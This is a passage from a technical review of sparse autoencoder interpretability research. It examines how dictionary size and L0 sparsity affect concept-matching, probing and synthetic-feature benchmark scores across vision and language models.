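Quadrupling the dictionary without raising L0 gave at most 15% of the increase in coverage. The rest appeared only when more latents were active on each image. By contrast, the larger dictionary at the same L0 gave between 72% and 88% of the increase in $R^2$ on ImageNet. So in these experiments, adding latents without raising L0 mostly made the CBM's scores easier to predict, and had little effect on how well the SAE's directions could rebuild the CBM's.

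How much activation alignment falls as the dictionary grows also depends on whether L0 is held fixed. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, alignment fell from 0.207 at expansion factor 1 to 0.151 at factor 4 when L0 grew with the dictionary. When L0 stayed at 10, it fell to 0.096, about twice as large a drop.

### Wider dictionaries for language models

SAEBench, the largest of these comparisons, applies eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The designs are ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated (which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) and P-anneal (which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training). Four of the evaluations are the ones described earlier that use labelled concepts. The other four test reconstruction, feature absorption, automatically generated descriptions of latents, and the removal of unwanted knowledge from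 the model.

The SAEs had 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 latents, at a range of sparsity levels. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions, or from Pythia-160M, which have 768. The expansion factors were therefore about 1.8, 7 and 28 on Gemma and 5, 21 and 85 on Pythia.

Wider dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but most designs tended to do worse on feature absorption and spurious correlation removal as their dictionaries grew. This fits the earlier account of absorption, in which each additional specific latent can take over cases from a general one. Spurious correlation removal is noisy, so small differences between widths on that measure mean little.

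Matryoshka SAEs were the exception. They reconstructed slightly less well than the best of the other designs but did much better on the tests of whether latents separate concepts, and their lead on those tests grew with width. This is probably because the first block of latents has to reconstruct the input on its own. If a general latent in that block doesn't fire on some cases of its concept, a specific latent in a later block can't make up for it, because the first block's reconstruction doesn't include later blocks. Adding latents at the end of the dictionary therefore does less damage to the general concepts at the start.

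The image results only partly agree with this. On COCO with CLIP, only Matryoshka's TAPAScore kept improving up to 2,048 latents, though its scores were lower overall than those of the other designs. On CUB with CLIP, its score peaked earliest. CUB's small number of bird photographs may explain the difference, since a nested design doesn't protect against overfitting.

The larger dictionaries did better on the chess and Othello labels. Those labels are exact and come with practically unlimited training data, so the main reasons small dictionaries did better on CUB did not apply.

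### How many latents a concept needs

A larger dictionary might also change how many latents it takes to represent a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using ReLU and TopK SAEs with expansion factors from 2 to 128. They treated a concept as a set of examples and asked which combination of latents picks out that set.

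Their combinations use AND, whereas the groups of Klotz and colleagues use OR. A combination is on only where all of its latents fire, so adding a latent can remove false positives but cannot recover a missed example. As we saw earlier, no single ReLU latent can pick out medium-sized objects when the network represents size along one direction. Two latents joined by AND can do it if one fires on everything larger than small and the other fires on everything smaller than large.

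Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite combination of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if and only if no other examples lie inside or arbitrarily close to the concept's convex hull. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the concept. "Small or large, but not medium" fails this condition because medium objects lie between small and large ones. A wider dictionary can't help in such cases, but two latents joined by OR could.

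They also count how many concepts a dictionary could represent if each had its own combination. With $n$ latents and at most $m$ in a combination, the number is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \binom{n}{j}.$$

The 312 bird attributes need at least 312 latents if each attribute has its own. If a pair of latents can also represent an attribute, the minimum by counting falls to 25, since 25 latents and their 300 pairs give 325 combinations. The number of labelled concepts is therefore not a minimum dictionary size, although training might not find 25 latents that match the attributes in this way.

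For the experiments, they used two collections of labelled data:

- Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, with 768-dimensional activations from the vision network DINOv3.
- Sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled with the review's rating of one to five stars, with 1,536-dimensional embeddings from OpenAI.

For each class, they ranked the latents by F1, tested the best one alone, then the best two combined, and so on up to 20, and recorded which number gave the highest F1 on test data. For "tench", a kind of fish, one ReLU latent at expansion factor 16 scored 0.446 and a combination of five scored 0.768. For one-star reviews, the score rose from 0.541 with one latent to 0.590 with three.

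L0 mattered more than width. At a given expansion factor, SAEs with a higher L0 needed more latents per concept (rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.82). Among ReLU SAEs with similar L0, wider ones tended to need fewer (correlations of −0.68 on Imagenette and −0.40 on Yelp). Grouping the TopK SAEs by L0 explained roughly half to four fifths of the variation in the best number of latents, the gain from combining latents, and the shape of the curve, while grouping them by expansion factor explained almost none.

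The ReLU result makes sense because, at the same L0, the latents of a wider dictionary fire on fewer inputs on average. They tend to be more selective, so fewer of them are needed to separate a concept from everything else. But if each latent already misses many examples of the concept, combining several with AND misses even more. In the sparsest SAEs, F1 usually fell as soon as a second latent was added.

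Needing fewer latents for a concept doesn't necessarily mean representing it better. The best ReLU result used several latents for 13 of the 15 classes, but when Zhang and colleagues considered both ReLU and TopK, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of them. Their procedure may also overstate how many latents a concept needs, because the latents with the highest individual scores can exclude the same false positives. Choosing each latent to complement the previous ones, as FBMP does for OR, might reach the same score with fewer latents.

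### Number of latents and number of dimensions

The studies are hard to compare because some report dictionary sizes and others report expansion factors. Klotz and colleagues name their networks but don't give the length of the activation vectors. The final vector has 1,024 entries in the standard version of their CLIP network, or 768 after a last projection, and 384 in their DINOv2 network. The table converts all the sizes.

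| Study | Dimensions | Latents | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and colleagues, CLIP | 1,024 or 768 | 128–4,096 | 0.13–4 or 0.17–5.3 |
| Klotz and colleagues, DINOv2 | 384 | 128–4,096 | 0.33–10.7 |
| Rocchi and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048–16,384 | 1–8 |
| Rocchi and colleagues, ViT and DINOv2 | 768 | 768–6,144 | 1–8 |
| Karvonen and colleagues, board games | 512 | 4,096–8,192 | 8–16 |
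| SAEBench, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 4,096–65,536 | 1.8–28 |
| SAEBench, Pythia-160M | 768 | 4,096–65,536 | 5.3–85 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Imagenette | 768 | 1,536–98,304 | 2–128 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Yelp | 1,536 | 3,072–196,608 | 2–128 |

With CLIP, the peaks at 256 and 512 latents on CUB correspond to expansion factors between 0.25 and 0.67. SAEs were originally used to give separate latents to more features than the space has dimensions, but these SAEs can't do that because they have fewer latents than dimensions. Klotz and colleagues attribute the decline at larger sizes to overcompleteness (having more latents than dimensions). But for Matryoshka and BatchTopK on CUB, the matching score began to fall at or before the point where the dictionary became overcomplete.

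The expansion factor is the dictionary size divided by the length of the activation vectors. It determines whether the latents could all be perpendicular, and it matters for scores based on directions, such as coverage. Dictionary size limits how many concepts can have their own latent and, together with L0, determines how often the average latent fires. A set of photographs contains the same concepts whichever network we use, although a network with longer activation vectors may represent more of them.

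The number of latents seems to be a better guide than the expansion factor when the aim is to match a list of concepts. On CUB, the matching scores peaked at the same sizes for CLIP and DINOv2: 256 latents for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. If the expansion factor determined the peak, the CLIP peaks should have come at two to three times as many latents as the DINOv2 peaks. The tested sizes were far enough apart that a small shift could have been missed, but a shift that large should have been visible for at least one design.

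In the other comparison, coverage on ImageNet jumped between expansion factors 2 and 4 for ResNet-50, and between factors 4 and 8 for ViT and DINOv2. The jumps occurred at similar numbers of latents, from 4,096 to 8,192 for ResNet-50 and from 3,072 to 6,144 for the others. L0 was also similar at those sizes, so it could explain the jumps instead of dictionary size. Either way, a recommendation of "factor 2" would put ResNet-50 and ViT at quite different points on their coverage curves.

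### Common and rare concepts

The best size also depends on how common the listed concepts are. Leaving a feature out of the SAE's dictionary adds roughly its frequency times its squared length to the average reconstruction error. For a feature of length one, this is 0.01 if it appears on one input in 100 and 0.00001 if it appears on one in 100,000. An SAE with few latents therefore reduces its loss most by using them for common features. Rarer features get their own latents only when the dictionary is large enough.

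In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic measured how common a concept must be to get its own latent. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They compared the results with how often each name appeared in the training data. A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent when its frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

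Even the largest dictionary, with about 12 million working latents, had no latent for many things the model could name. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. If they had tested only major cities and common foods, the smaller dictionaries would have looked much more complete.

Suppose a network represents 10,000 features, and the labelled list contains the 200 most common. An SAE with 500 latents that learns the 500 most common features matches the whole list. One with 5,000 latents that learns the 5,000 most common features gets the same raw matching score, and a lower score after subtracting the untrained baseline, which rises with size. Selecting by the baseline-adjusted score would therefore favour the smaller SAE, even though the larger one finds far more unlabelled concepts.

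Large dictionaries have a further disadvantage on common concepts when K stays fixed. The average CUB image has 32 of the 312 attributes, so the average attribute appears in about 10% of images. With K = 32 and 4,096 latents, the average latent fires on 0.8% of images. Even if such a latent fires only on images with an attribute of average frequency, its F1 score for that attribute is 0.14, and a group of three such latents that never overlap scores 0.37. The matched latents must fire much more often than average to score higher.

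With 312 latents, the average latent fires as often as the average attribute occurs. This size lies between the peaks for Matryoshka and BatchTopK. The match may be partly coincidence, since TopK peaked at 2,048 latents with the same K, but it suggests that the peaks depend on K and the list of attributes as well as on what the network represents.

Researchers often remove rare concepts from their lists for good statistical reasons, and this makes the bias stronger. For example, Rocchi and colleagues used only the 168 bird attributes that occur in enough species. They applied the same strategy to ImageNet, also filtering out doubtful annotations, and kept 3,545 of 5,305 concepts.

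Keeping the rare concepts doesn't always solve the problem, because a larger dictionary can learn a rare concept only if the data contains enough examples. In a TopK SAE with 256 latents, Klotz and colleagues found that none of the four images that most activated the latents matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. They blame the small number of such birds in the training data. If they are right, adding latents would not have helped. Templeton and colleagues, however, had enough text that dictionary size was the main limit. A researcher can check which limit applies by scoring common and rare concepts separately at each size. If the scores for rare concepts are still rising at the size with the best overall average, that size is probably too small for finding unlabelled concepts of similar rarity.

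## What the labels say about the sparsity level

In several of the comparisons above, L0 affected the scores at least as much as dictionary size did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of L0 are wrong, because an SAE trained at them learns latents that mix several features. Many researchers, however, choose L0 by preference, after plotting reconstruction error against L0 for each design and picking the design with the lowest curve.

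### Five features, then fifty

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first test uses artificial activations built from five perpendicular features. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so an input has two on average. One feature, A, tends to appear with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE trained at L0 = 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started a second SAE at this correct solution and trained it at L0 = 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of A.

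When A tended to be absent where the others were present, the four latents picked up a negative amount of A instead. There was no mixing without correlation, and mixing worsened as L0 fell further below 2. Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most topics in a text exclude most others. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of the Harry Potter direction. Steering the model by adding that latent's direction to the activations would also subtract a little of the Harry Potter direction.

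The larger test has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and about 11 present at once. An SAE trained at L0 = 11 learned the true features. At L0 = 5, every latent was a mixture, and latents for common features were the worst affected. On 100,000 new inputs, the SAE trained at L0 = 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, made of the true features and also limited to L0 = 5, had an error of 4.88. Part of the gap may come from the offset that a trained SAE adds to every reconstruction, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set it to zero in the correct dictionary. But the trained SAE had the lower error whenever L0 was below 11, so a researcher who compared the two on a plot of error against L0 would reject the correct dictionary.

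### Why training rewards the mixture

For example, suppose "red" appears alone on 40% of inputs, "red" and "square" appear together on another 40%, the rest are empty, and only one latent can be active on each input. With separate latents for "red" and "square", the SAE loses one of the two features on every red square, so the average error is 0.4. If we turn the "red" latent towards "square", so that it mixes 0.6 "red" with 0.4 "square", it fits bare red less well but red squares much better, and the average error falls to 0.154. If we instead leave the "red" latent alone and replace the "square" latent with a "red square" latent, the error is zero, as with the composite dictionary in the earlier example.

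Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of features. Suppose that on some inputs a feature is present but the limit K stops its latent from firing, while another latent fires. Turning the latent that fires slightly towards the omitted feature then always lowers the average error. For example, suppose there are two features of length one, and we turn the first feature's latent by a tenth towards the second feature. On an input where both features are present but only the first latent fires, the error falls from 1 to 0.80. On an input where only the first feature is present, it rises from 0 to 0.01. For a small enough turn, the decrease outweighs the increase however rare the first kind of input is. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and training will move away from it.

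The proof assumes perpendicular features, an encoder that mirrors the decoder, and no offsets. The missing offsets probably explain one disagreement with the experiments. The proof implies that an SAE will mix features that occur together even if they are uncorrelated, but the five-feature SAE did not mix uncorrelated features. A trained SAE can use its offset to add the average amount of whatever it leaves out. Turning a latent's direction then helps only if the missing feature occurs either more often or less often than usual when that latent fires.

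For plain TopK, the proof holds whenever some inputs have more than K features, though its authors describe it as a result about K below the average number of features present. If the average and K are both 11, many inputs have 12 or more features. BatchTopK, which they used in most of their experiments, can give those inputs extra latents, which plain TopK cannot do. They did not test TopK on its own and expect it to behave similarly, but their argument implies that its K should be somewhat above the average.

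### Too many active latents

At L0 = 18, the 50-feature SAE also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct. The cause is different here because an SAE that can use more latents than there are features present can rebuild the same input in several ways. In the red-square example at K = 2, the simple and composite dictionaries had equal error. Wrong latents no longer give a lower loss than correct ones, but the SAE can still learn them.

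Because of this asymmetry, a trainer who adjusts L0 during a run should start high and lower it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two more SAEs on the 50-feature data, changing L0 steadily over the first 25,000 steps and holding it at 11 for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, while the one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

JumpReLU seems to need less precise tuning. In the same toy model, a wide range of sparsity coefficients produced an L0 close to 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the training recipe they used, which Anthropic had published, so other versions of JumpReLU may behave differently.

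### A warning sign that needs no labels

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

If two latents follow perpendicular features but each also contains a 0.3 share of a third, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. $c_{\text{dec}}$ can also distinguish dictionaries that the loss cannot. In the red-square example, the four simple latents are perpendicular and score 0, while the four composites score 0.33 because "red square" overlaps with "red circle" and "blue square".

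A low value does not show that the latents match features. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations are nearly perpendicular and would score about 0.017, so an untrained dictionary would look excellent. The measure is only useful for comparing trained SAEs. It also barely changes when features split. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and splitting one concept among ten latents makes only 45 of those pairs more similar. The average rises when a large share of the latents have a component in common, which is the pattern that too low an L0 produces.

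### Language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared this measure with labels. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained three SAEs for each value of L0, each on 500 million tokens, and scored them by k-sparse probing on more than 100 labelled tasks.

In both models the probing score peaked at an L0 of around 200. At lower values $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply, as in the toy model, and the bend where this rise began was also around 200. Above the bend, Llama's curve has a clear minimum, but Gemma's lowest point lies somewhere on a long, almost flat stretch, so it would have been a poor guide to the probing peak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used the bend. The choice is reasonable, but the agreement would be more impressive if they had fixed the rule in advance.

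If the labelled tasks concern common properties of text, they could favour a high L0 because its latents fire more often, whether or not those latents are cleaner. The average latent fires on about one token in 655 at L0 = 50 and one in 164 at L0 = 200. But the similarity measure, which doesn't depend on the tasks, also worsens below L0 = 200, so mixing is the more likely explanation.

Another experiment, on a different layer of Gemma, compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU using 16 latents per task. The similarity measure was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU lost much less probing accuracy than BatchTopK. Most scores were between about 0.78 and 0.84 over L0 values that ran into the thousands, so even a badly chosen L0 lowered the score by only a few hundredths. A classifier can probably undo some of the mixing by combining 16 latents,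 which isn't possible for someone reading latents one at a time.

The correct L0 may differ between latents. To check how mixed the latents were, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected the model's activations onto the latent directions. The projections should be mostly close to zero for clean latents and more spread out for mixed ones. The spread was wide at L0 = 10 and L0 = 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750 most values were even closer to zero, but some formed a separate group of very large values. They suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK ends up with one threshold for the whole dictionary, which would explain why JumpReLU, with one for each latent, performs better.

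Most of the open SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up have an L0 below 100. If their results carry over, many of those SAEs contain mixed latents. That is very uncertain, because they tested only a few layers of two small models and considered only features that correspond to single directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, and for networks with no labelled tasks, such as models of biology or chemistry. Both uses still require training a series of SAEs. They also tried lowering L0 automatically during training until $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is noisy, responds slowly to changes in L0, and hardly changes just above the bend.

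### Counting bits

Another proposal that needs no labels treats the SAE as a compression scheme and picks the setting with the shortest total description. To transmit an activation vector, we could send the list of active latents and their strengths. Naming one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so naming 32 takes 384. With 8,192 latents, each name takes 13 bits, but if 28 latents then gave the same error, the names would take only 364. The larger dictionary would then be the better choice, ignoring the bits needed to send the strengths and the dictionary itself.

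Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the rule cannot choose L0 for a given dictionary size, because description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes the error. The objection holds for the rule as they describe it. One could also count the bits needed to correct the remaining error, but then someone has to decide how precisely to correct it, and requiring more precision will tend to favour a higher L0. Counting these bits would not prevent mixing either. If two dictionaries have the same size and the same L0, the one with the lower error needs fewer correction bits, and when L0 is below its true value, the mixed dictionary has the lower error.

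### Vision networks

The image studies suggest much smaller values. Klotz and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents on CLIP activations, setting K to 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128.

| Score | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score, corrected for the untrained baseline | Peaks at K = 16 to 32, then falls sharply | Stable up to K = 32, then falls |
| TAPAScore | Highest at small K; matching rules disagree at larger K | Peaks at K = 32 for every matching rule |

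The paper concludes that 16 to 32 active latents is the best range, and that too many active latents harm interpretability in the same way as too many latents overall. The scores on COCO support this well. The TAPAScore on CUB is less clear, because it partly recovered at large K and was erratic for single latents.

Frequency alone does not explain the peak on CUB. With 1,024 latents, the average latent fires as often as the average attribute when K is about 105, where the matching score is already well below its peak. But the decline may partly come from the score treating each latent as either on or off. Raising K from 32 to 128 adds 96 weaker activations per image, and the score counts them the same as the first 32. If a latent responded strongly to red wings and weakly to many other things, its precision would fall sharply. Weak responses matter much less in k-sparse probing. Repeating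 the image test with a separate threshold for each latent would show how much of the decline comes from the dictionary itself.

Rocchi and colleagues varied the share of active latents in TopK SAEs with an expansion factor of 4. Their main text recommends a range of about "0.01–0.05%", but the percent sign must be a mistake. The appendix lists each target alongside the observed share of inactive latents, and a target of 0.012 leaves 0.988 inactive. The targets are therefore fractions, and the recommended range is 1% to 5% of latents. As printed, the range would mean about one to four active latents out of 8,192, fewer than in any SAE they tested. Their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were as follows, with L0 calculated from the targets.

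| Active share | L0 | Coverage | R² | Geometric alignment | Activation alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 10 | 0.050 | 0.744 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.143 |
| 0.24% | 20 | 0.230 | 0.746 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.137 |
| 0.5% | 41 | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| 1.2% | 98 | 0.937 | 0.794 | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.138 |
| 2.4% | 197 | 0.957 | 0.794 | 0.122 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| 5% | 410 | 0.965 | 0.779 | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
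| 10% | 819 | 0.963 | 0.762 | 0.093 | 0.151 | 0.147 |

The sparsity recommendation has better support than the one for factor 2, because some scores peak inside the range. On ImageNet, $R^2$ was highest at 1.2% for all three networks, though only slightly for ResNet-50, and activation alignment was highest between 1.2% and 5%. The rise in coverage adds little support, since untrained SAEs also score highly on it.

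The bird photographs in CUB show no such peak. For all three networks, activation alignment was highest at the largest target tried. $R^2$ was also highest there for ViT and DINOv2, while for ResNet-50 it was at or near 1 at every target, probably because of overfitting. F1 on CUB fell for every network as more latents became active, for example from 0.127 to 0.085 for ViT, although Rocchi and colleagues write that it improves substantially. The largest targets also overstate how many latents were active. With a target of 10% on CUB, the ResNet-50 SAE had only 3.6% of its latents active on an average image, presumably because no others had a positive activation to keep.

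### Setting K from the number of labels

Klotz and colleagues based the K = 32 in their main experiments on the average number of attributes per CUB image, not on this sweep. The toy models suggest that L0 should equal the number of features present, which makes the attribute count an attractive guide to K. But annotators counted only the attributes on their list, and a network may also represent the branch the bird is sitting on, the blur of the background or the direction of the light. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents may capture low-level or background concepts.

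If so, the rule will tend to set L0 too low. Nobody has tested this inference directly on CUB, but the toy model shows what the error would look like. If annotators had labelled only the 25 most common of the 50 features, they would have counted 7.6 per input instead of 11. An SAE with 50 latents trained at L0 = 7.6 would be in the range where training favours latents that mix features, and this would damage the labelled features as well as the unlabelled ones.

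Counting labels can also overestimate the number of features in an image. A brown bird may have separate labels for brown wings, a brown back and a brown crown, while the network represents them with one feature for brown and a few for parts of the body. The network may not represent some labelled attributes at all. A small dictionary also has no latents for rarer features, so it can use fewer latents on an image. For CUB, these errors could partly cancel, and K = 32 could be about right by luck.

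COCO is a better test of the rule because it has so few labels. It lists 80 kinds of object, and an everyday photograph shows only a handful of them, so the rule would give a single-digit K. Klotz and colleagues instead kept the value from CUB, and in their sweep the TAPAScore on COCO was higher at K = 32 than at 8 or 16. Counting the labels would have led to a worse setting than using the scores computed from them.

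Counting the labelled concepts misses everything that is not on the list, but scores on those concepts can still show that L0 is too low, because mixing also affects their latents. The probing tasks for Gemma and Llama cover a tiny part of what those models represent, so counting them could not have given the figure of 200, yet the scores still fell when L0 was too low. This works only if unlisted features mix into the latents for the listed ones. If the listed concepts are unusually strong in the activations, their latents may be unaffected by a value of K that damages the rest.

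### Why size and L0 have to vary together

The best L0 depends on how many features the dictionary can hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by training SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. They expected such an SAE to learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are present on average, and its latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6. The latents still contained traces of the other 25 features, because a dictionary that is too small mixes features even at the best L0.

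Doubling the dictionary from 25 to 50 latents raised the best L0 by 45%, from 7.6 to 11. The best L0 rose less than the dictionary size because the added features were rarer. The two common ways of comparing sizes don't allow for this, so they compare the larger dictionary at a worse setting than the smaller one. Klotz and colleagues kept K fixed, which would leave the 50-latent SAE at an L0 of 7.6, well below its best value. Rocchi and colleagues kept the share of active latents fixed, which would put it at 15.2, well above its best value.

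The values from real networks don't follow a simple rule either.

| Network and data | Latents | Best or recommended L0 | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on CUB and COCO | 1,024 | 16–32 | 1.6–3.1% |
| ViT and DINOv2 on CUB and ImageNet | 3,072 | 31–154 | 1–5% |
| ResNet-50 on CUB and ImageNet | 8,192 | 82–410 | 1–5% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B on text | 32,768 | About 200 | About 0.6% |

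Larger dictionaries in this table have a higher L0 but, at least in the language models, a smaller share of active latents, as the toy model would suggest. This is only a rough pattern, because the networks, data and scores also differ between rows. It still shows that neither K = 32 nor "1% to 5%" is safe to copy to another dictionary. With 32,768 latents, "1% to 5%" would mean 328 to 1,638 active latents per token.

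Neither image study tested every combination of dictionary size and sparsity. For TopK on CLIP, Klotz and colleagues tried six sizes at K = 32 and five values of K at 1,024 latents, which is 10 of 30 combinations. K = 32 activates a quarter of a 128-latent dictionary on every image, but less than 1% of a 4,096-latent one. TopK's scores may therefore have dropped at the largest sizes because K = 32 was too low for them. Rocchi and colleagues tried four expansion factors with 0.5% of latents active and seven sparsity levels at factor 4, which is 10 of 28 combinations. Their recommendation of factor 2 therefore comes from SAEs sparser than the range they recommend.

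A full grid takes a lot of compute, especially with several random starts for each combination to see whether the differences exceed the noise. The trainer can use less by training each size at three values of K, such as 16, 32 and 64, and extending the range for any size that scores best at the lowest or highest value. The trainer can then compare each size at its best K. If the best K is the same for every size, the original comparison was fair. If it rises with size, a peak at a moderate size may have occurred because the original K suited only that size.

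## Whether the scores track true features and separate close settings

A grid of settings always has a best score, even if all the settings are equally good. Before trusting the top-scoring setting, we need to know whether SAEs with more accurate latents get higher scores, and whether the gaps between settings are larger than the noise. Checking accuracy requires artificial data, where every feature is known.

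### An artificial model with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds an artificial model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Weaker correlations link features across the whole model. The features range from common to rare, and an average of 34 are active on each input.

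The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are also too small to hold everything. Two scores compare it with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, using the pairing with the highest total similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} \lvert w_j \cdot f_i \rvert ,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $f_i$ is the direction of the feature paired with it, and $n$ is the number of latents. The F1 score takes the feature most similar to each latent, measures how well the latent's firing matches that feature's presence, and averages over latents. MCC depends only on directions, while F1 depends mainly on when the latents fire.

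Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both scores. When the features overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs explained even more of the variance, but their MCC and F1 fell.

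Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached an F1 of 0.974. SAEs also fell well short of probes on the chess positions and bird photographs. A mismatch between the listed concepts and the network's features might explain those gaps, but it can't explain this one. The comparison does favour the probes somewhat, because each probe's threshold was tuned for F1, while a latent counted as on whenever it was above zero.

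A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so the two scores can lead to different choices of L0. In later measurements by Chanin, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for four of the designs and peaked between 25 and 30 for Matryoshka, while MCC rose gently or levelled off. Even someone who knew every feature would therefore have to decide whether it matters more to recover the features' directions or to match when they fire before choosing L0. This may partly explain why matching scores on images, which penalise every false firing, were best with 16 to 32 active latents, while probing scores on language models were best with about 200.

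Results on artificial data also depend on how the data is constructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design, and the plain L1 design had the highest MCC. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in another artificial dataset, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recovery depended on the number of features. The directions learned by TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones with 3,072 equally common features, but only 0.18 with 12,288 features, not far above what random directions would score.

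Nobody knows which of these datasets is most like a real network, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present theirs as a minimum test. A design that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a language model, though one that passes may still fail there.

### Which benchmark scores agree with the truth

Chanin's audit of SAEBench, published in May 2026, used this artificial model to test three of the benchmark's scores. He trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and seven L0 values, and replaced the human concepts in each evaluation with known features. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. Other tasks combined features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to separate features for the capital and lower-case letter.

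The table shows rank correlations across the 35 SAEs for features common enough that an SAE of this size should learn them. A useful score should correlate positively with MCC, F1 or both.

| Score | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| k-sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
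| k-sparse probing, combined features | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| k-sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing did best, though it has two weaknesses. With 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones. Probing also ignores latent directions. Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired as before but had an unrelated direction, and its probing accuracy did not change beyond the noise. A researcher who wants to steer a model by adding latent directions therefore also needs a score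 that is sensitive to them, such as RAVEL, which fell from 0.70 to 0.29 after the shuffle.

With 10 deletions, TPP had almost no correlation with MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. It correlated better with MCC when the tasks used rare features that the SAEs had no room for, so Chanin suspects that TPP partly measures how features mix.

Even with 10 deletions, where SCR looks acceptable, a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a single unwanted feature, so deleting ten latents also removes nine other features, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents would lose less. With 50 or more deletions, better SAEs tended to score lower. The correlation for 10 deletions also varied from 0.90 to −0.10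 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the features fired, although each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

A score can track true features on average and still be too noisy to separate two settings. To measure the noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B. The SAE never changed, so any variation came from the evaluation.

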